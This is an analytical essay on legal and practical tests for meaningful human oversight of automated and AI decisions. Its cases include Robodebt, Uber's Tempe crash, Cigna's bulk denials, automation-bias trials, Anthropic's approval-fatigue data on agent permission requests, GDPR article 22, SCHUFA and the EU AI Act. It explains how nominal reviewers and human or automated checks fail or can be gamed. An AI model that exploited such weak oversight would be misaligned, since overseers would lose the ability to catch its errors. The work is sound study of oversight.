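UNCITRAL chose non-discrimination over functional equivalence for its 2024 Model Law. The official guide explains that the drafters did not try to identify what human-centred requirements were for or how an automated system might meet them. They accepted that automated contracting doesn't always have a clear equivalent in dealings between people. They also wanted to avoid separate contract rules for deals with and without human involvement.

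The choice suits contracts, because the objective theory never depended much on a human reviewing each deal. It would suit official decisions less well. If a court may not object that no official considered an asylum refusal, the applicant loses a protection that contract law never promised anyone. Functional equivalence would at least force the legislature to list what the official did: apply the criteria, notice unusual facts, explain the result and defend it before a court.

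### The techniques and the five roles

The table shows how far each technique can fill the roles that a missing human leaves empty.

| Technique | Source of agreement | Bearer of a state of mind | Holder of a qualification | Controller at the moment of action | Person who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming | Can supply it | Only if the clause covers it | Can treat it as met | No | Only if the clause names one |
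| Broad reading | Often, from outward signs | Sometimes, from how people set up the system | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on the court |
| Barring the objection | Keeps the deal valid | No | No | No | Needs a separate rule on attribution |
| New human role | Rarely its purpose | Only what the new person knows | Yes, if the law sets a standard | Partly | Yes, for their own lapses |
| Duty on a company | A company can agree | Avoids the need, if liability is strict | Yes, by licensing the company | The company must arrange it | Yes |
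| Rewriting around the result | Poor fit if consent is the purpose | Can remove the need | Replaces it with a performance test | Can remove the need | Needs a duty-holder |

The effect of deeming varies more than that of any other technique, because it depends on what the clause covers. Section 495A of the Migration Act names the person responsible, while article 34 bis leaves that to each country. The state-of-mind column is the hardest to fill, because many statutes let an official act only if "satisfied" of something, and it can be unclear whether a clause that deems the official to have decided also deems them to have been satisfied. The National Health Act arguably does both, since it covers anything else "related to making a decision".

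Combining techniques fills more of the table than using one alone. The Model Law combines them in articles 5 and 7, and Great Britain does so in its scheme for self-driving cars.

### Robodebt

The main objection to deeming is that it removes a legal obstacle without replacing the work the human did. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the usual cautionary example, though its history has to be interpreted carefully.

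Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months, would have an average income of A$500 a fortnight. The system would count that A$500 as undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand repayment unless the student could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

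Officers had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, handling about 20,000 cases a year, and could ask employers for records. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In July 2023 a royal commission also found the scheme unlawful (Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)).

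The deeming provision in social security law, section 6A, did not cause this. Officials chose the averaging method even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it would not comply with the law. Deeming could not have made the debts lawful either. Section 6A can make a computer's decision count as the department head's own, but a department head who used the same averages by hand would also have had no legal basis for the debts. The section also included nothing to make up for the loss of the officer who used to telephone the employer.

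### Can conditions replace the person?

Defenders of deeming reply that a legislature can attach conditions that serve the same purpose as the human, as article 34 bis does. The royal commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that departments explain their systems in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems.

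Some newer Australian Acts include safeguards of this kind. Under a 2024 law on text message senders, the telecoms regulator's chair must publish that a computer is making decisions and list the provisions it applies. The Attorney-General's Department notes that older provisions sometimes grant only the authority to automate.

The reply is persuasive for tasks that somebody can describe in advance. A program can send unusual cases to an official, as in Germany, and an auditor can check a sample of results against payslips. Either measure might have exposed Robodebt within weeks. Review on request is weaker because it depends on people knowing that the computer's decision is wrong and having the energy to challenge it. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that an unlawful scheme can do considerable harm before complaints and court cases stop it.

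Conditions are a poorer substitute for discretion. An official deciding whether it would be fair to cancel Pintarich's interest has no complete list of relevant facts and must be able to recognise a reason that nobody wrote down. A language model might do this well, but its developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Publishing the business rules, the safeguard that suits a simple program, therefore reveals little about such a model. For decisions like these, Germany's requirement that the legislature authorise each kind of automation separately is safer than a general clause covering every power in an Act.

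Australia still has no general framework. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a computer has determined an outcome and let humans override it. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to a news report on her website (2026). The Attorney-General is leading that work (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Meanwhile, the existing provisions stay in force, including those with no safeguards.

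## What happens when the human is there in name only

An organisation can also automate a task without a change in the law by keeping a person to approve whatever the software produces. That person is a *nominal human* if they formally make the decision but lack the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. The doctor named on a prescription in the last phase of Utah's plan for Doctronic would be one.

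A human supervisor is there in name only when the working conditions keep them from reliably catching errors. A radiologist with three seconds per scan would miss many tumours however hard they tried. A radiologist with good images, plenty of time and the power to call a patient back may still miss a tumour, but courts and licensing boards have long experience with errors of that kind. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether a careful, competent colleague working under the same conditions would probably have caught the error. If so, the fault lies with the supervisor, and if not, it lies with whoever designed the job.

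### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system, despite having had only limited control over it.

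Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US rules make the pilots responsible throughout.

The idea makes one claim about control and another about blame, and one can be true without the other, as was partly the case in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

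| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
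| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably respond so fast. Nobody could, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, not to wait for an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes, and Uber's three-week course included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. She streamed a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time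 the car was moving.

A careful operator would therefore probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so Vasquez was not strictly an operator in name only. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

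Uber had made such a lapse both more likely and more dangerous:

- It had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might interfere with its own.
- Its software would not brake hard if hard braking could only soften a collision, and it gave the operator no warning during the one-second delay.
- In autumn 2017 it had replaced two-person crews with a single operator.
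- It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In under a year, the checks it did make had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber later simulated the crash with updated software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

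The criminal case was much narrower. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county who took the case because the local office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk's office gave no further reasons, according to Jones Day (2019). In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and lost its permission to test in Arizona. It announced the sale of its self-driving unit in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

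Elish's term describes that distribution of criminal blame well, but it would mislead if it suggested that Vasquez was blameless. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Uber could also have prevented it, or at least made it less likely, by making several decisions differently months earlier, but nobody at Uber was charged for those decisions.

### Refusing claims in bulk

Doctors who refused claims for Cigna, a large US health insurer, had little opportunity to do their job properly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna had built a system that let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

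A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "we literally click and submit", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Even a careful doctor could not have assessed a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds without the file. The doctors were licensed, so a rule requiring a licensed doctor to sign each refusal would not by itself have changed anything.

Cigna has defended the technology as a way to verify coding. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

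The published figures don't show how many of the 300,000 quick refusals were mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from a congressional inquiry, which noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure and won about 80% of those appeals (ProPublica). That success rate may not apply to the 300,000, because the appeals concerned requests made before treatment and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

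### Doctors who receive wrong advice

People with enough time and information can also defer to software too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

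Training does not reliably stop people from accepting an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

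An AI's citations can make its errors harder for a human reviewer to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that showing reviewers more evidence always helps them catch errors.

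Another 2026 study, in *Nature Medicine*, was more encouraging. It tested nearly 800 people on skin conditions, from members of the public to primary care doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the doctors' accuracy held steady. But doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Having doctors give their opinion before they see the AI's seems a simple precaution, but it isn't a complete one, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had also answered first.

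### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents can ask their users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its programming agent gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone does not show that they approve without checking, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may just disagree with plans more often.

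In an Anthropic experiment, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Users stopped only six of the dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but every user would have had to keep answering every request.

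Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But in real use, a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

### Radiologists who found more cancers

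Some combinations of people and AI work well. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI first sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest, with the AI's help to spot suspicious areas. About 90% of scans needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

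*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths.

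The trial measured what radiologists and AI found together, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A small eye-tracking study of ten British readers, which Sánchez also reviews, did test this. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Both results can be true because a system that rarely misses a cancer can improve screening overall even if people seldom notice its misses.

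Three differences probably help to explain why the Swedish radiologists did better than Cigna's doctors or the users of programming agents.

| | Swedish radiologists | Cigna's doctors | Users of a programming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read a scan, with help in finding suspicious areas | Approve refusals in batches, without the files | Approve one command at a time |
| Workload | 44% less reading than before | 1.2 seconds per claim | Up to hundreds of requests a day |
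| Feedback | Follow-up tests on patients they call back | An occasional appeal | Often none, unless something visibly breaks |

A radiologist can check a suspicious area by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez suggests this is why, in one trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores on complex cases (76% with it, 74% without), even though the model alone scored 92%.

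The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, whereas an agent that needs constant approval adds to its user's. US insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of those refusals, according to PBS News Hour, so a doctor who refused a claim by mistake would seldom have received feedback about the error. None of these studies varied task, workload and feedback separately, so nobody can yet say which matters most.

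### One reviewer and 4,000 outputs

Suppose Daniel works an eight-hour shift without breaks, approving letters that an AI agent writes to benefits applicants, and 1% of the letters contain a serious error. The table compares a day with 400 letters and a day with 4,000. The detection rates are assumptions, and the overall rate for Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, falls between them.

| | 400 letters | 4,000 letters |
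|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 72 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Letters with errors | 4 | 40 |
| Assumed detection rate | 30% | 10% |
| Errors caught, on average | 1.2 | 4 |
| Errors that Daniel signs for | 2.8 | 36 |

On the busier day, Daniel signs off on nearly 13 times as many errors. He also catches more than three times as many, so a manager who counts only his catches will think he has improved. His overall accuracy is no better a measure, because a reviewer who approved every letter without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

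Most of the increase comes from the higher volume of letters. Even if Daniel could still catch 30% of errors at 7.2 seconds per letter, he would sign 28 faulty letters a day. Hiring nine more reviewers would reduce each person's total to 2.8, but the agency would still send out 28 a day.

The agency could copy the Swedish trial instead. Software would rank the 4,000 letters by risk, and Daniel would spend 72 seconds on each of the riskiest 400. If those contained 30 of the 40 errors, he would catch nine, more than twice as many as by skimming everything. The gain depends entirely on the ranking, since a random 400 would contain only about four errors, and he would catch one or two. The other 3,600 letters would go out without human approval. A law that required a person to approve every letter would forbid this arrangement, even when the arrangement would catch more errors.

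### What else can go wrong

The 36 errors harm the people who receive the letters, and they also harm Daniel, whose name is on every letter. Blame can be misplaced even if the software is very accurate, since a single bad letter may end his career. Doctors have a further difficulty because, as Sánchez points out, they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and also for ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

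False reassurance may harm the public. Someone who reads that a named official approved their letter may assume that a person considered their case, and so decide not to appeal. The same assurance might persuade a legislature to allow a system it would otherwise have rejected. People can lose this chance to object even on a day when Daniel has only 400 letters to review, if they believe his review is more reliable than it is.

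A nominal human can also delay legal reform. California created its notices for driverless cars because police had no driver to ticket. In Arizona, prosecutors could charge the driver, so the case ended without any court deciding what a company owes the public when it assigns one person to monitor an unfinished system. Legislators have less reason to act while a human is formally responsible, though it is hard to prove that a law would have changed sooner without one.

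### Reasons to keep the person anyway

Catching one error in ten is better than catching none. If each error could kill somebody, the four that Daniel catches on a busy day would easily justify his salary. He may also notice a pattern across letters, such as a sudden run of refusals to people from the same town. Software can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, so noticing the pattern might prevent more harm than all his individual corrections.

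Keeping people involved in the work also preserves their ability to take it back. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. This is early evidence, since other things may have changed over those months. But an organisation that dismissed its reviewers altogether would presumably lose their skills faster.

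A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling software that was right. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that a 2026 essay in *JAMA* raised the possibility that doctors' supervision sometimes reduces accuracy. So the case for keeping Daniel depends on what he can do with his time.

Most of the benefits come from the employee noticing patterns and stopping the system, and neither requires him to approve 4,000 letters. He would be more useful with fewer letters, the authority to halt the agent, and regular feedback on whether he catches errors his employer planted to test him. The employer would then also know his detection rate. If it won't provide those conditions, it should remove his name from the letters and take responsibility for them itself.

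## Legal tests for real human involvement

People's rights can depend on whether a human reviewer really decides anything. Under EU data protection law, software may make important decisions about people by itself only in limited circumstances. The restriction does not apply if a human makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

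Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

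Under European regulators' guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". This rules out a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation escape the article by paying someone to click "approve". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes these guidelines. The UK Information Commissioner's Office summarised the same guidance in 2019, saying that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not apply recommendations routinely.

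The Dutch draft also gives examples of mistakes that a human reviewer could catch. Software may flag a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or mark a warehouse worker as a poor performer for arriving late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer could catch these mistakes only if they were free to consider facts that the software didn't take into account. Without that freedom, the decision may still count as solely automated.

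When a reviewer meets the standard, article 22 does not apply, so the person affected does not have the article's special rights to contest the decision. If a token reviewer passes as a real one, that person gets neither a human decision nor those rights.

In October 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions*, by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. If a court accepts that people took part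 in the permanent deactivations, it may have to decide whether they did enough.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

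The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

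The ruling prevents companies from avoiding article 22 by splitting a decision between them. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that ranks job applicants may be making the decision even if a manager later signs the rejection letters.

But the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong, and it didn't examine what bank employees did with the scores. Employees who checked every file carefully might also follow a low score almost every time if the scores were accurate.

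### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

In February 2026, the UK replaced its version of article 22 with new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, but they must inform the person affected, allow them to respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

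Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's behaviour or characteristics. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, under which particular cases are "to be taken to be" meaningful involvement or not. A minister could use this power to make a token check legally sufficient.

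The intelligence services are subject to a much weaker test. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the result, so Daniel would satisfy the test even on a day with 4,000 letters.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) proposed criteria for real human involvement in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. Every decision needs a review before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some people without a review, and human involvement in designing the system doesn't count.

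This is only the regulator's draft view. Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a duty to write a statutory code on the subject, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. It covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It mainly requires the company that builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using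 the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. The new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, is 2 December 2027. That date applies to chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include articles 14 and 26. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow in 2028.

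### Five conditions and the evidence for them

These laws and guidelines suggest five conditions for a real decision-maker, though none sets out all five clearly. Much of the evidence in the table comes from the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a legal test.

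| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, and logs of how long reviewers spend on each case | Typical approvals that take a few seconds |
| Information | Access to the full file and the system's reasons, and a way to contact the person affected | A screen that shows only the recommendation |
| Competence | Training on known failures, and regular tests of reviewers' decisions without the software | Reviewers who can't explain decisions they approved |
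| Authority | A written power to override results and halt the system, with records of its use | Overrides that need a manager's consent when approvals don't |
| Freedom from penalty | Appraisals and pay that are no worse for reviewers who disagree | Targets that count overrides against the reviewer |

Paperwork is weak evidence for the last two. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

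Fear is even harder to document than a lack of power. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to overrule the system in case it later turns out to be right. Managers can also apply pressure without a written policy. The Dutch draft gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Auditors would probably learn more from confidential interviews with reviewers than from the staff handbook.

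### What a low override rate can hide

A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still miss errors, so regulators also need to measure results. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's 2019 warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output. Evidence of that assessment is essential because a low override rate may mean either careless reviewers or accurate software. At the other extreme, the EDPS treats frequent intervention as a sign that the system is badly designed and not ready for use.

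Suppose two benefits offices each review 10,000 automated decisions and correctly override 100 of them. Each office also secretly inserts 50 decisions with known errors and removes them before they reach the public.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, excluding planted cases | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated real errors (100 ÷ detection rate) | 125 | 1,000 |
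| Estimated errors that reviewers missed | 25 | 900 |

The override rates are identical, but Office B probably sends out 36 times as many errors. Because 50 is a small sample, Office B's true detection rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, which would mean between about 460 and 3,000 real errors. Even so, the test clearly separates the two offices. The EDPS recommends planting errors regularly and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

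An organisation could easily game this test by warning staff beforehand, running it on quiet mornings or planting obvious errors, such as a pension for a four-year-old. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted cases by their invented names. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the test must also count correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

An outside auditor could prevent most of this by choosing when to plant cases and basing them on real mistakes found on appeal. These mistakes are a biased sample, because people appeal only against errors they notice, but they are better than errors the organisation invents.

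### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that rules of this kind can do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments accept risky algorithms on the condition that a human oversees them.
2. The condition makes an algorithm safe only if the human can catch its errors and biases.
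3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The algorithm's flaws therefore remain.
5. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, and moves blame from the agency and its supplier to the employee at the screen.
6. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

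The third premise is too strong as a general claim, as the Swedish breast screening trial suggests, but it describes the reviewers of Cigna's claims well. The fifth is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human review. The Ofqual case gives Green some support, since public protests, not an overseer, led the government to abandon the algorithm's grades.

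*Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) is largely as pessimistic. The EDPS quotes its warning that combining people and software can "foster the worst of both worlds". But the paper challenges the assumption behind Green's second premise, that the human is there to catch errors. It identifies eight other purposes, including explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, taking responsibility and deliberately slowing a process down. It recommends that lawmakers specify which purpose the human serves, then regulate the whole system of software, people, interface and working conditions, as governments already do for railways and nuclear plants.

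How to measure a person's involvement depends on what their job is. Someone whose job is to explain a refusal to a grieving widow could do it well without ever overriding the software, and testing whether they catch planted errors would reveal little about their work. They would need time with her and a clear account of the reasons for the refusal.

The stated purpose of Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Catching errors is central to that purpose, so Green's objection applies fully unless someone tests whether overseers succeed. The aims of Article 22 of the GDPR are less clear. The Dutch authority connects it to human dignity as well as to correcting mistakes, so a reviewer could serve part of its purpose even with a mediocre record of catching errors. For rules that rely on people to catch errors, Green's demand for evidence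 in advance is the better safeguard, because a stated purpose changes little if nobody checks whether the human achieves it.

### Have the duties changed anything?

Recent evidence suggests that organisations often comply in name only. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, the ICO's 2026 report *Recruitment Rewired* found that many employers who claimed to review automated hiring decisions did so inconsistently or superficially. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions inconsistent human involvement. These findings don't show whether applicants would have fared better with proper reviews.

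In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions, some with an AI's recommendations. Those with recommendations were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. The decisions were hypothetical, but the result suggests that the mere presence of a human overseer does not remove bias.

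Uber has stopped the practices that led to its fine, so enforcement can change conduct. But it remains largely untested whether a legal duty of oversight reduces wrong decisions. Regulators could use the delay to article 14 to find out, by measuring error rates in high-risk systems before December 2027 and again afterwards.

### Thousands of steps an hour

In October 2026 the ICO reminded companies that they remain responsible for personal data when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports. It also called for evidence on how organisations control AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

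Suppose a bank's agent handles requests from borrowers who can't keep up with their payments. It takes 3,600 steps an hour, such as opening a statement or searching a database, and needs about 90 steps for each request. If a person needed six minutes to assess each step, the bank would need 360 reviewers. But the agent makes only 40 significant decisions about people an hour, which four reviewers could handle.

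The bank can therefore meet the test here, though SCHUFA shows that counting only final decisions is risky. If the agent writes a one-paragraph summary calling a borrower unreliable, and reviewers almost always follow it, the summary may be the real decision. Reviewers would need to see the bank statements as well as the summary. If the bank's agents made 3,600 significant decisions an hour, it would again need 360 reviewers.

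Alternatively, people can approve limits in advance. Under the ICO's draft, software makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards to accept. A bank manager could similarly decide that every borrower who asks gets a one-month payment break. If the manager instead lets the agent offer "a suitable plan of up to 12 months", the agent evaluates each borrower and makes the decision, even though the manager set the maximum.

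| | Approving each decision | Approving limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Grows with the number of decisions | Mostly spent before the agent starts |
| What it can catch | Unusual facts in one person's case | Any action outside the limits, at any speed |
| What it misses | Whatever a hurried reviewer overlooks | Harm within the limits |
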